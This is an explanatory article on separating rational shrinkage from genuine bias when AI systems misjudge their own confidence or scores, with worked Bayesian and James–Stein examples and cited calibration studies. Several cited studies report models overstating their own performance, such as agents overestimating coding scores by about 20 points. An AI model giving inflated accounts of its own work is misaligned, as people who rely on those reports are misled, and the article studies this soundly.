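# How to tell rational shrinkage from genuine bias when an AI system is miscalibrated

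## Why miscalibration alone does not show bias

Language models can estimate their own performance, such as how likely an answer is to be right or how many questions on a test they got right. People use these estimates to decide which answers to check and which jobs to hand over. The estimates often miss in a consistent direction. Bias can cause this, but so can shrinkage, which is a rational response to noisy evidence. A judge who shrinks an estimate moves it from what the evidence alone suggests toward what they expected beforehand, which statisticians call the prior. This gives the best estimate when the evidence is noisy, but it also produces consistent errors.

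Suppose two models each get 90 out of 100 test questions right, and the first, before being told its score, estimates 81 for itself and 72 for the second. These estimates could come from poor self-knowledge and some self-flattery, but they could also be sensible given limited evidence. If models usually score about 60 on such tests and the first model has only a rough impression of how its answers went, a sensible estimate of its own score lies somewhere between 60 and that impression. It may have weaker evidence about the second model, perhaps only a name, which would give it more reason to stay near 60. Names do carry information. In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026), the name alone accounted for almost all of Claude's ability to rank AI systems by benchmark score. Whether 81 and 72 are faults depends on what evidence the model had, which can't be determined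 from the scores alone.

### Measuring the gap

A judge is calibrated when stated confidence agrees with the frequency of being right: of the claims given 80%, 80% are true. Miscalibration is any systematic gap between the two, whatever its cause. The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, take the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average those differences, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

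ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − confidence in bin|

Here is an invented example with 100 answers in three bins.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 14 | 70% | −10 points |
| 80% | 30 | 24 | 80% | 0 points |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | +15 points |

The ECE is 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 15, or 9.5 points. The signed gap, which is average confidence minus the hit rate (the share of all answers that are correct), is 83.5 − 78, or +5.5 points. The signed gap shows whether the system is overconfident or underconfident on average, but the underconfidence in the top row cancels part of the overconfidence in the bottom row. The ECE counts both errors in full but doesn't show their direction. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports both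 figures for eleven models. Averaged over the paper's question sets, the models' stated confidence was 88% and their hit rate was 79%, a signed gap of +9 points.

Neither figure measures how much a model knows. A model that gave 78% to every answer in the table would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence would be useless for deciding which answers to check. A model with a larger gap between confidence and accuracy can also have the better Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (lower is better). In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy and Claude Fable 5's was 5.7 points below, yet Fable scored slightly better (0.070 against 0.073).

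A high share of confident mistakes also does not show overconfidence by itself. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that models from six laboratories stated more than 80% confidence in 72% of their wrong answers. But even a perfectly calibrated judge who gives 90% confidence to each of a thousand answers will get about a hundred of them wrong. The audit's comparison of confidence with accuracy is better evidence, because the models routinely report 90–100% confidence and are right far less often.

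Most of this evidence comes from outside the companies. The GPT-4 report included calibration curves. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) lists the reports on major models since then, including GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and finds no calibration metrics in any of them.

### Where the confidence figure comes from

Researchers get a confidence figure from a language model in three main ways, which *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) calls verbalized, probability-based and consistency-based.

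The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a number. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) uses this method partly because it works even when a company doesn't share a model's internal probabilities. Scale Labs does the same for its leaderboard on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard expert questions.

Token probability requires access to the model's workings. A language model writes in small pieces of text, called tokens, and computes a probability for each possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read the probabilities of the option letters and rescale them to sum to one. Michael and colleagues point out that this method can mislead when the model reasons in writing first and names its answer there, because the probability of repeating that letter is then high whether or not the answer is right.

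Agreement among samples needs only repetition. The researcher puts the same question several times and takes the share of answers that match.

The same answers can look calibrated or underconfident depending on how confidence is measured. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of asking a model for a numerical confidence, along with a third measure, agreement among samples, on 99 trivia questions. The model, DeepSeek Flash, got 91% of them right. The confidence it stated along with each answer was close to calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.029. When a second prompt asked for the probability that the same answer was true, the average was only 78%, which made the model look underconfident by 13 points. Rewording the second prompt without changing its meaning moved between 4% and 9% of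 answers across an 80% threshold. Agreement among samples was a worse guide to correctness, partly because all three extra samples repeated the mistake in four of the model's nine errors.

Meyer and colleagues also had to fix errors in the answer key. Before they did, measured accuracy was 86%, and some of the apparent overconfidence came from correct answers that had been marked wrong.

In older models, the way a prompt asks for confidence can greatly affect measured miscalibration. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o expert-level physics questions. Its ECE was 43 points when the prompt asked for an answer and a confidence together, but 21 points when a separate prompt asked how many of ten questions it could answer. Accuracy barely changed. Because changing the prompt roughly halved the error, at least part of the error came from how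 confidence was measured. Inferring bias from it therefore requires first specifying which report counts as the model's judgment.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

The word "overconfidence" covers three different errors, which Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separated in 2008.

Overestimation is judging one's own performance to be better than it was. For example, a student overestimates his performance if he thinks he got five questions right on a ten-item quiz when he got three.

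Overplacement is judging oneself to be better, relative to others, than one is, like a student who believes hers was the best score in the class when half the class beat her. Moore and Healy measure it by taking the difference a person believes in and subtracting the real one:

overplacement = (own estimated score − other's estimated score) − (own actual score − other's actual score)

For the model in the opening case, this gives (81 − 72) − (90 − 90), so the model overplaces itself by 9 points. It also underestimates itself by 9 points, so "overconfident" and "underconfident" are both fair descriptions of it. Xu and colleagues subtract self from others, which reverses the sign, so readers should check the sign when they compare published figures. The "others" in their study were personas, such as a layman or an expert, that the same model played.

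Overprecision is being too certain that one's estimate is close to the truth. Suppose a model gives a 90% confidence range for its score on each of many tests. If only half the scores fall inside their ranges, the ranges are too narrow, even if the estimates at their centres are right on average.

Most studies of language models measure confidence one answer at a time, which cannot separate overestimation from overprecision. Moore and Healy explain why with a question from an older experiment about whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. Someone who is too sure of "liqueur" overestimates their chance of having answered correctly and is also too certain of a belief, and the same number expresses both errors. Being too sure that "precious stone" is wrong doesn't separate them either, because it means being too sure of "liqueur".

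When people estimate a total score, they can be overprecise and still underestimate how well they did. A student, for example, can be convinced that she failed an exam she passed. Asking for both an estimate of the total and how certain the respondent is of it therefore separates the two errors. The Social Science Prediction Platform's *Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models* describes a 2026 study in which Moore gives people and models the same guessing task and derives all three measures of overconfidence from their estimates.

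### Splitting the error

Calibration compares a report with the truth. To find bias, one needs a third quantity between them: the rational benchmark, meaning the estimate that is best given the information the judge had. The observed error then splits in two:

report − truth = (report − benchmark) + (benchmark − truth)

Only the first bracket can contain genuine bias, which is a systematic departure of the report from the benchmark. A departure that varies at random from case to case is noise. The second bracket is the error caused by missing information, which even the best possible judge would make.

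The same error can occur with no bias or with bias in either direction. In the opening case, the report is 81 and the truth is 90, so the error is −9. If the model's evidence supported 81, the bias is 0, and the full −9 is the gap between what the evidence supported and the truth. If the evidence supported 86, the bias is −5 and the gap is −4, so the report understates the model. If the evidence supported only 75, the bias is +6 and the gap is −15, so the report overstates the model relative to the evidence, even though it is still below the truth.

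Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, calculate their benchmark for a simple decision. The benchmark is the expected score of an agent who makes perfect use of the available information. In the example, someone must decide each evening whether to salt a parking lot. Salting on a night without frost loses 10 points, failing to salt on a freezing night loses 100, and the right choice loses nothing. The forecast puts the chance of frost at about 0.6%, 4.8%, 10.6% or 15.9%, each equally often. The best policy is to salt whenever the chance is above 10%. It loses 5.69 points a night on average, compared with 7.96 for someone who ignores the forecast. With hindsight, a critic could have avoided every loss and would find that salting was unnecessary on about nine in ten nights with a 10.6% forecast, but salting was still the correct decision on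 all of those nights given the forecast.

Wu and colleagues can compute this because they wrote the rules that generate the weather. When a model or a person estimates a test score, the evidence is a signal, an impression that nobody else sees. Moore and Healy acknowledge that without the signal they can say little about whether an individual uses evidence well, though they can say more about averages. The philosopher Kevin Dorst has worked out when we can infer irrationality from a calibration gap.

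In *AgentTime* (2026), Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 estimated their scores on programming tasks without access to the official tests, and overestimated them by about 20 points on average. Their estimates also had little correlation with how well they had done on each task. Missing information could explain the weak correlation, since a model that can't tell its good runs from its bad ones has no reason to vary its estimate. But its estimates should then be close to its average score, not 20 points above it. The overestimate must have another cause, either a prior that was too optimistic about this benchmark or a genuine bias in how the models reported their scores.

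A bigger gap raises the same problem. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave at least an even chance of settling. Its estimates averaged 62%, and it settled about 10%. Picking problems by these estimates favours those whose estimates happen to be too high. But a judge with a sound prior would have discounted the estimates for this reason and shown no gap on average. So the model either failed to discount or started from a prior that was much too optimistic about open conjectures. Bias is a plausible part of such a large gap, but we can't tell from the two averages how large a part.

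### Why the cause matters

If a model is miscalibrated because it lacks information, supplying that information should reduce the miscalibration. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident about its chances of success. After seeing their own failures in the prompt, some models became less overconfident and made better decisions about which tasks to attempt. Others did not, and a lack of evidence is a weak explanation for their overconfidence. On longer tasks, several leading models became more overconfident as they worked, even though they had more evidence about how the work was going.

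More information also helps little when a model relies on bad information. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) attributes the gap between model forecasts and market prices mainly to facts that models recall confidently but wrongly, and much less to facts they cannot recall.

Bias calls for correction or retraining, but successful retraining does not prove that the original fault was bias. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained an open model on 7,076 news questions that had already resolved, using rewards that are highest, on average, for an honest probability. On new questions, the best-calibrated version cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.110 to 0.043. Its ability to rank likely events above unlikely ones rose only from 0.725 to 0.741, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This pattern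 suggests that training repaired a bias more than it added knowledge. However, only 27% of the training questions had resolved "yes", so training could also have taught the model how rare "yes" is, which would be a gain in prior information.

The repair may also fail to carry over to other domains. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten models to predict their own accuracy. The trained confidence followed true accuracy on questions close to the training data. In other domains, it followed how consistently the model gave the same answer, which doesn't help detect errors that a model makes consistently.

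Treating shrinkage as bias makes the model less accurate. If 81 was the best estimate from its evidence, an engineer who trains it to answer 90 in that situation increases its error on all the other tests that give it the same evidence but turn out lower.

The cause of the miscalibration makes no difference, though, to the person relying on the number when they use it. If the model in the opening case decides who gets the next job, it will keep the job for itself over an equally good rival, whether because it is biased or because it lacks evidence. People are also poorly placed to catch such errors. *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) reports a study in which access to AI advice cut the share of "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3%, while accuracy fell from 27% to 9%.

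## How a rational estimate shrinks toward a prior

The model in the opening case got 90 questions right and estimated 81. Suppose it knows that scores on such tests average 60, with a standard deviation of 15. This is its prior. Its signal is an impression of how the test went, which equals the true score plus an error. The error averages zero and has a standard deviation of 10, so the impression is imprecise but neither flattering nor harsh on average. Suppose also that scores and errors both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. (A normal curve runs slightly past 100, which a test score can't, but this makes little difference here.)

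### Combining the prior with the signal

Let t be the true score, m the prior mean (60), A the prior variance (15², or 225), x the signal and V the variance of its error (10², or 100). By Bayes' rule, the probability of a true score t, given the signal, is proportional to how common t is multiplied by how readily t produces that signal:

p(t given x) ∝ exp[−(t − m)² ÷ 2A] × exp[−(x − t)² ÷ 2V]

Multiplying the two exponentials adds their exponents. Collecting the terms that contain t gives

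−½ × [t² × (1/A + 1/V) − 2t × (m/A + x/V)]

This is the exponent of another normal curve. It peaks where its derivative is zero, which is where t × (1/A + 1/V) = m/A + x/V. Solving for t gives the estimate:

estimate = (m/A + x/V) ÷ (1/A + 1/V) = m + B × (x − m), where B = A ÷ (A + V)

A normal curve is symmetric, so its peak is also its mean, and the mean is the estimate with the lowest expected squared error. Under other penalties for error, a different estimate can be best. Here B, the weight on the signal, is 225/325, or 0.69, and the prior gets the remaining 0.31.

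With a signal of 90, the estimate is 60 + 0.69 × 30, or about 81, so the model's answer of 81 was the best it could give under these assumptions. Weaker evidence about the second model would lower the weight, and a weight of 0.4 would give the estimate of 72 in the opening case.

It is rational to discount a signal of 90 even if the signal is right on average. True scores of 80 and 100 are equally likely to produce that signal, since each is ten points away from it. But under this prior, a score of 80 is about 14 times as common as a score of 100, so most signals of 90 come from lower scores with a lucky error. Moore and Healy give the example of a student who thinks she got everything right and then reflects that there must have been some trick questions.

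Using the raw signal as the estimate gives a mean squared error of 100. Shrinking it toward the prior reduces this to B × V, or about 69, so the typical error falls from 10 points to 8.3.

The benefit is uneven, however. Over many tests with a true score of 90, the signals average 90 and the estimates average 80.8. When the true score is 30, the estimates average 39.2. At a fixed true score, the mean squared error of the shrunk estimate is

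B² × V + (1 − B)² × (t − m)²

The shrunk estimate has an expected squared error of 48 when the true score is 60, the prior mean, but 133 when the true score is 30 or 90, compared with 100 for the raw signal. Shrinkage increases the expected error whenever the true score is more than about 23 points from the prior mean, which happens on about 12% of tests. The model can't identify those tests in advance because it has only the signal, and for every possible signal the shrunk estimate has the lowest expected squared error.

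### Sorting by truth and sorting by estimate

A researcher who knows the true scores can group the tests in two ways, which lead to opposite conclusions about the same estimates.

One way is to sort by truth. On all the tests where the model scored 90, its estimates average 80.8, so it seems to underrate itself by 9 points. On the tests where it scored 30, it seems to overrate itself by 9 points. The regression of estimate on truth has a slope of 0.69:

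average estimate, given the truth = 60 + 0.69 × (truth − 60)

The other way is to sort by estimate. Every test on which the model estimated 80.8 had a signal of 90, and the true scores behind a signal of 90 average 80.8. The same holds at every other level, so the regression of truth on estimate has a slope of 1:

average truth, given the estimate = estimate

The slopes differ because a regression slope is the covariance of the two quantities divided by the variance of the one used for sorting. The covariance of estimate and truth is B × A, or 156. Sorting by true score, which has a variance of 225, gives a slope of 156/225, or 0.69. Sorting by estimate, which has a variance of 156, gives a slope of 1. Rational estimates therefore vary less than the true scores, with a standard deviation of 12.5 compared with 15.

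| Report | Standard deviation | Slope of report on truth | Slope of truth on report | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw signal | 18.0 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 100 |
| Rational estimate | 12.5 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 69 |
| Estimate stretched to match the spread of true scores | 15.0 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 76 |

The raw signal looks perfect when cases are sorted by true score, but when the signal is 90, the true score averages only 80.8. The last row multiplies the signal's distance from 60 by the square root of B to correct estimates that seem too close to 60. This restores the right spread but raises the error. *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression*, a textbook chapter by Efron and Hastie, makes the same point about shrinkage in general.

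Statisticians call an estimator biased if, at a fixed true value, its average misses that value. By that definition the rational estimate is biased and the raw signal is not. But the rational estimate has no genuine bias, because it is the benchmark against which genuine bias is measured. Moore and Healy trace the apparent error to a difference in information, since the researcher knows the true score and the judge doesn't. A test for genuine bias can sort cases by estimate because, unlike sorting by true value, this doesn't use information the judge lacked.

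Shrinkage toward a correct prior also can't make a judge too optimistic overall, because the estimates and the true scores both average 60 across all the tests the prior describes. It can produce an average gap between estimates and true scores on a batch of unusually hard tests, because choosing such a batch is another way of sorting by true score.

### Shrinkage without a subjective prior

James and Stein proved in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss* (1961) that shrinkage can reduce error even when nobody has a prior. This matters because we have so far taken the prior as given, and a sceptic could object that a free choice of prior can make almost any estimate look rational.

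Take N unrelated quantities, each measured once with the same known error variance V. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement. The James–Stein rule instead pulls all the measurements toward a common point, by an amount that depends on the data. In the version that pulls them toward their own average, the estimate for quantity i is

average + [1 − (N − 3) × V ÷ S] × (measurement i − average)

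where S is the sum of the squared distances of the measurements from their average. This is the earlier formula with the average in place of the prior mean and the square bracket in place of B. If the measurements differ by little more than noise alone would produce, S is small and the rule shrinks them heavily. If they differ by much more, it barely moves them.

With at least four quantities, this rule has a lower expected total squared error than the raw measurements, whatever the true values are. Three quantities are enough if the common point is fixed in advance. When the error variance is 1, the raw measurements have an expected total squared error equal to the number of quantities. James and Stein calculated that the shrunk estimates have an expected total squared error of 2 if every true value lies exactly at the common point, and that this rises toward the error of the raw measurements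 as the true values move away from that point.

Estimating the prior from the data adds surprisingly little error. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, a textbook chapter by Efron, works out the case of ten quantities whose true values vary as much as the noise in their measurements. In this case, the James–Stein estimator's expected error is only 20% higher than it would be with the correct prior.

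Stigler (1990) explains the result with two regression lines. Using a measurement as the estimate relies on the line that predicts measurements from true values, but the task is to predict true values from measurements. The James–Stein rule approximates the line for that task. Francis Galton knew in the 1880s that the two lines differ, and by 1923 Truman Kelley was pulling observed educational test scores toward the average for this reason. With only two quantities, a single line passes through both points, so the two fitted lines coincide and the advantage disappears.

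Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, applied the rule to the batting averages (the share of at-bats that end in a hit) of 18 major-league players. They used each player's first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict his average for the rest of the season. The group's average over those first at-bats was .265. On a transformed scale that makes the noise roughly equal across players, the rule gave a weight of 0.21 to a player's own record and 0.79 to the group average.

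| Player | First 45 at-bats | Shrunk prediction | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .286 | .298 |
| Johnstone | .333 | .277 | .222 |
| Scott | .222 | .254 | .303 |
| E. Rodriguez | .222 | .254 | .226 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .316 |

Total squared error on the transformed scale fell from 17.56 to 5.01, and the shrunk prediction was closer for 15 of the 18 players.

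Here too, the results look different depending on whether players are sorted by prediction or by outcome. The six players with the highest predictions were predicted to average .280 and hit .281, though with so few players, such close agreement is partly luck. But the six who hit best over the rest of the season averaged .304, against predictions of .267, and the six who hit worst averaged .224, against predictions of .258. The method's predictions were far more accurate than the players' own records, but someone who looked only at the best and worst hitters would conclude that it underrates good players and overrates bad ones.

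The guarantee covers only the total error. Clemente, Rodriguez and a third player, Swoboda, got worse predictions from the rule than from their own early records. Efron's chapter shows the problem more clearly in a simulation with ten true values, nine of them between −0.81 and 1.89 and the tenth at 4. Shrinkage reduced the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13 and improved the estimates of the first nine, but it nearly doubled the error for the tenth, from 1.08 to 2.04. One compromise is to cap how far shrinkage can move any estimate from its measurement. In Efron's version of the baseball calculation, a cap of one standard error raises Clemente's prediction from .294 to .334 and gives up about a tenth of the overall gain.

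The theorem also doesn't determine which quantities to pool. Vassend, Sober and Fitelson, in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, discuss an example that adds the share of foreign cars in Chicago to the batting averages. The guarantee still holds for the enlarged set, and it holds even if someone records Clemente's failures and everyone else's hits. His failure rate of .600 then shrinks toward the others' much lower figures, which makes him look like an even better hitter than his early record suggests, whereas recording his hits makes him look worse. The theorem therefore supports shrinkage as a policy for reducing total error, but defending a particular estimate also requires a reason to think that the other cases are informative about this one.

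### What carries over to probabilities

When a confidence report concerns a single answer, the best report is a probability, and Bayes' rule takes a simpler form:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the evidence occurs when the answer is right than when it is wrong. Suppose a model gets 30% of the questions on a hard test right, so the odds that a particular answer is right are 3 to 7 before any evidence about it. If the likelihood ratio is 2, the odds become 6 to 7, a probability of 46%. If it is 10, they become 30 to 7, or 81%.

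Shrinkage here means that when evidence is weak, the reported confidence stays near the base rate, which is how often answers of this kind are right. The base rate can be far from 50%. On an easy test where the model gets 90% of answers right, evidence that doubles the odds that an answer is right raises the estimate from 90% to about 95%.

How answers are sorted matters for probabilities too. If the base rate and the likelihood ratios are correct, 46% of the answers assigned a probability of 46% are right, so the reports are calibrated. Sorting the same answers by truth makes every report look wrong, because each is then compared with 100% if the answer was right or 0% if it was wrong. Counting a model's confident mistakes has the same flaw, because it also sorts by truth.

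An ideal estimate of a test score usually falls short of a high true score, so shrinkage appears as a gap between the two. A calibration chart instead sorts answers by stated confidence, so ideal probabilities show no gap between confidence and accuracy, however much they have shrunk. If a gap appears across all the questions that the base rate describes, rational shrinkage toward that base rate can't fully explain it.

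*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur et al., 2026) tested whether more shrinkage would improve real forecasts. The paper used GPT-5.1 with news search to forecast events, and clustered each question with related ones, such as its opposite. Pulling each forecast toward its cluster's average improved the Brier score by only 0.9%. Doing the same on a log-odds scale made it 2.3% worse. The cluster average is a doubtful prior, because the probabilities of an event and its opposite average 50% however likely the event is.

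Language models have a reputation for hedging toward 50%, so Yuan and colleagues also tried moving the forecasts away from 50%. That made the score 1.7% worse. They tried only one strength of correction, but the result is evidence against the forecasts being heavily hedged to begin with. Averaging ten runs of the forecaster improved the score by 6.6%, far more than either adjustment. Averaging reduces noise in the signal that shrinkage can only allow for.

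### When shrinkage stops being rational

An estimate can lie between the signal and the prior and still be poor. The formula gives the best estimate only if the prior, the assumed noise and the choice of comparison cases are all sound.

Suppose the judge believes that scores average 75 when they really average 60. Every estimate then rises by 0.31 × 15, or 4.6 points. At every level of the estimate, the true scores are on average 4.6 points lower than estimated. The mean squared error rises from 69 to 91, which is still lower than the raw signal's 100. Ignoring the prior would reduce the error only if the prior mean were wrong by more than 18 points.

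Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, deliberately induced this kind of error. They had nine language models estimate quantities such as the ratio of two line lengths. The models' errors generally grew when the prompt gave a misleading range for earlier values.

A prior can be rational even if it is wrong. A judge whose past tests were unusually easy may have had good reason to expect 75. But if the judge also had a representative record averaging 60 and ignored it, the error is genuine bias.

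A judge who misjudges the noise gives the signal the wrong weight. If the judge thinks the signal's error has a standard deviation of 20 when it is 10, the weight drops from 0.69 to 0.36, and a true 90 gets an average estimate of 70.8. The overall mean squared error is 105, which is worse than not shrinking. Sorting cases by estimate reveals the mistake, because the true score averages 79 when the judge says 70. A prior that is too narrow also pulls estimates too far toward its mean, and Efron and Morris warn that misjudging the prior's spread can cause gross errors.

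The opposite mistake is to trust the signal too much. A judge that thinks the error is only 5 points gives the signal a weight of 0.9. Its mean squared error is 83 instead of 69, and when it estimates 87, the true score averages only about 81. It is also overprecise, because it expects its estimates to be off by about 5 points when they are typically off by 9. This mistake is harder to spot because on tests with a true score of 90, the judge's estimates average 87, which is closer to the true score than the rational 80.8.

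A pull toward the middle doesn't show that a judge is handling noise well, because a fixed habit of giving middling answers would look the same. The right weight on the prior depends on how noisy the evidence is, so Ma and colleagues checked whether models relied more on their prior when the evidence got worse, for instance when the researchers blurred the images. The more accurate models generally adjusted in the right direction. The score counted only direction, though, so it doesn't show whether the models shrank their estimates by the right amount.

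The prior can also be correct for a group of cases, which statisticians call the reference class, but wrong for the case at hand. For example, Efron and Hastie point out that a baseball fan would have known that Clemente had led the league in batting over several previous years, and wouldn't have pooled him with 17 ordinary hitters.

A more specific prior can make estimates of test scores more accurate. Suppose half of the tests are easy, with an average score of 72, and half are hard, with an average of 48. Scores within each kind have a standard deviation of 9, and all the scores together have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 15. A judge who uses 60 as the prior mean for every test has a mean squared error of 69. A judge who recognises the kind of test and uses 72 or 48 accordingly reduces the error to 45. *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (2025) also fits the prior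 to known features of each case to make the prior narrower and the estimates more accurate. But a narrower class has fewer past cases from which to learn its average.

The judge that uses a prior of 60 for every test underestimates its scores on easy tests by 3.7 points on average and overestimates them on hard tests by the same amount. These errors are rational if the judge couldn't have distinguished easy tests from hard ones, since 60 was then the right prior. Otherwise they are a genuine bias, because the judge didn't use available evidence.

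## Why judgments of others shrink more than judgments of oneself

In the opening case, the first model estimated 81 for itself and 72 for the second model, although both got 90 questions right. Giving less weight to the evidence about the second model would produce that gap. Moore and Healy explain why a sensible judge would do so by assuming that, after a test, people have imperfect information about how they did and even worse information about how anyone else did.

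### One impression, two estimates

Moore and Healy split each score into two parts. S is the easiness of the test, meaning the average score on it, and is the same for everyone. L is a personal part, which covers a test-taker's skill and luck relative to others:

own score = S + L

another person's score = S + L′

Before the test, the test-taker expects S to be around m, with variance vS. She expects each personal part to be around zero, with variance vL, so she doesn't expect to do better or worse than others. After the test, but before she learns her score, she has an impression of it. This signal, y, equals her score plus an error with mean zero and variance vE. She has no signal about the other person.

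If all these quantities follow normal distributions, the best estimate of either score is m plus some multiple of y − m. The multiple is the covariance of that score with the signal, divided by the variance of the signal, which is vS + vL + vE. Her own score has both S and L in common with the signal, so its covariance is vS + vL. The other person's score has only S in common with it, so its covariance is vS. This gives

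estimate of own score = m + (vS + vL) ÷ (vS + vL + vE) × (y − m)

estimate of another's score = m + vS ÷ (vS + vL + vE) × (y − m)

The remaining weight, which goes to the prior, is vE ÷ (vS + vL + vE) for her own score and (vL + vE) ÷ (vS + vL + vE) for the other person's. She has to allow for the error in her impression in both estimates, but when she estimates the other person's score, she also has to allow for the skill or luck that made her own score unlike theirs.

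In the 2008 paper, the second of these weights appears where the first belongs, apparently a misprint. With that weight, a test-taker who knew her own score exactly would still move her estimate of it toward the prior, but according to the paper, her estimate should then equal the signal. The two estimates would also be identical, and the theory is meant to explain the gap between them.

Suppose the test has ten questions, m is 5, vS is 4, vL is 2 and vE is 1. The prior then gets a weight of 1/7 for her own score and 3/7 for the other person's. If her impression is 9 right answers, she should estimate 8.4 for herself and 7.3 for the other person. If her impression is 1 right answer, she should estimate 1.6 for herself and 2.7 for the other person. She should also be less sure about the other person, since her typical error is 0.9 points for her own score and 1.9 for theirs.

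The opening case, with a prior variance of 225 and an error variance of 100, fits the same formulas. If 130 of the 225 comes from differences between tests and 95 from differences between models, a signal of 90 leads the first model to estimate 81 for itself and 72 for the second. The only information it needs about the second model is that the second model took the same test.

### Why overestimation and overplacement run in opposite directions

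Suppose the average score is 9 on an easy quiz and 1 on a hard one. Errors in people's impressions cancel out on average, so the average test-taker makes the following estimates.

| | Easy quiz | Hard quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 9 | 1 |
| Estimate of own score | 8.4 | 1.6 |
| Estimate of another's score | 7.3 | 2.7 |
| Overestimation | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Overplacement | +1.1 | −1.1 |

The table lists Moore and Healy's four predictions. On easy tests, people underestimate their own scores but overplace themselves relative to others. On hard tests, they overestimate their own scores but underplace themselves.

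The two errors have opposite signs because they compare the same estimate with different things. Overestimation compares it with the true score, which has not shrunk at all. Overplacement compares it with the estimate for the other person, which has shrunk more. If s is the average score on a quiz, the average errors are

overestimation = −vE ÷ (vS + vL + vE) × (s − m)

overplacement = vL ÷ (vS + vL + vE) × (s − m)

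The errors also have different causes. Overestimation and underestimation come from noise in the test-taker's impression of her own score, so they disappear if she learns her score exactly. She still overplaces herself on the easy quiz, though, by 1.3 points instead of 1.1. Overplacement and underplacement come from differences between people, and would disappear if everyone who took the same quiz got the same score.

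Neither error is a genuine bias in this example, because both appear only when a researcher sorts the quizzes by their true difficulty. Most test-takers can therefore sensibly believe that they did better than others on an easy quiz, although the number who can is limited.

Earlier research seemed inconsistent partly because studies of overestimation tended to use hard tasks, such as difficult trivia, while studies of overplacement tended to use easy ones, such as driving. Moore and Healy also apply the theory to risks, treating a rare event like a low score. Smokers overestimate their chance of getting lung cancer, yet believe they are less likely than other smokers to get it. Both beliefs make sense if smokers know little about their own risk and even less about other people's.

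### The quiz experiment

Moore and Healy tested the predictions on 82 students, who each took 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions, with an easy, a medium and a hard quiz on each of six topics. Before each quiz, the students gave a probability for each score from 0 to 10, both for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant. They did this again after the quiz, before seeing the answers. They then marked their own quiz, predicted the other person's score once more, and learned the actual score.

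The students earned more for higher scores, and also earned money for accurate predictions. Each prediction paid, in dollars,

1 + 2 × (probability given to the actual score) − (sum of the squares of all eleven probabilities)

This quadratic scoring rule pays $2 for complete certainty in the right score and nothing for complete certainty in a wrong one. If someone believes the probabilities are q but reports p, the expected payment is 1 + Σq² − Σ(p − q)². This is highest when p equals q, so people maximize their expected payment by reporting what they believe.

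The averages below combine figures from the 2008 paper and *Bayesian Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy's shorter account of the same experiment. The overplacement figures correct for small differences between the students' actual scores and those of the people they judged.

| Quiz | Expected own score before | Estimate of own score after | Estimate of other's score after | Actual own score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
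|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5.16 | 8.64 | 8.26 | 8.86 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.30 | 5.93 | 6.15 | 5.92 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 5.63 | 1.50 | 2.95 | 0.71 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

All four predictions held. Across the 18 quizzes, overestimation and overplacement correlated at −0.64. Among students taking the same quiz, however, the correlation was +0.29, because a student who overestimates her own score raises both measures. A study with only one level of difficulty could therefore make the two errors look like a single trait.

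Estimates of others also shrank more, as the theory requires. On hard quizzes, participants' average estimate of their own score was about a sixth of the way from the actual average to the prior expectation, and their average estimate of the other person's score was almost halfway. These figures are close to the 1/7 and 3/7 in the worked example.

Shrinkage was much weaker on easy quizzes, at about 6% for oneself and about 17% for others. Moore and Healy suggest that people had better information on these quizzes, because they know whether they have correctly named the capital of the United States but may not know whether they have correctly named the best-selling album.

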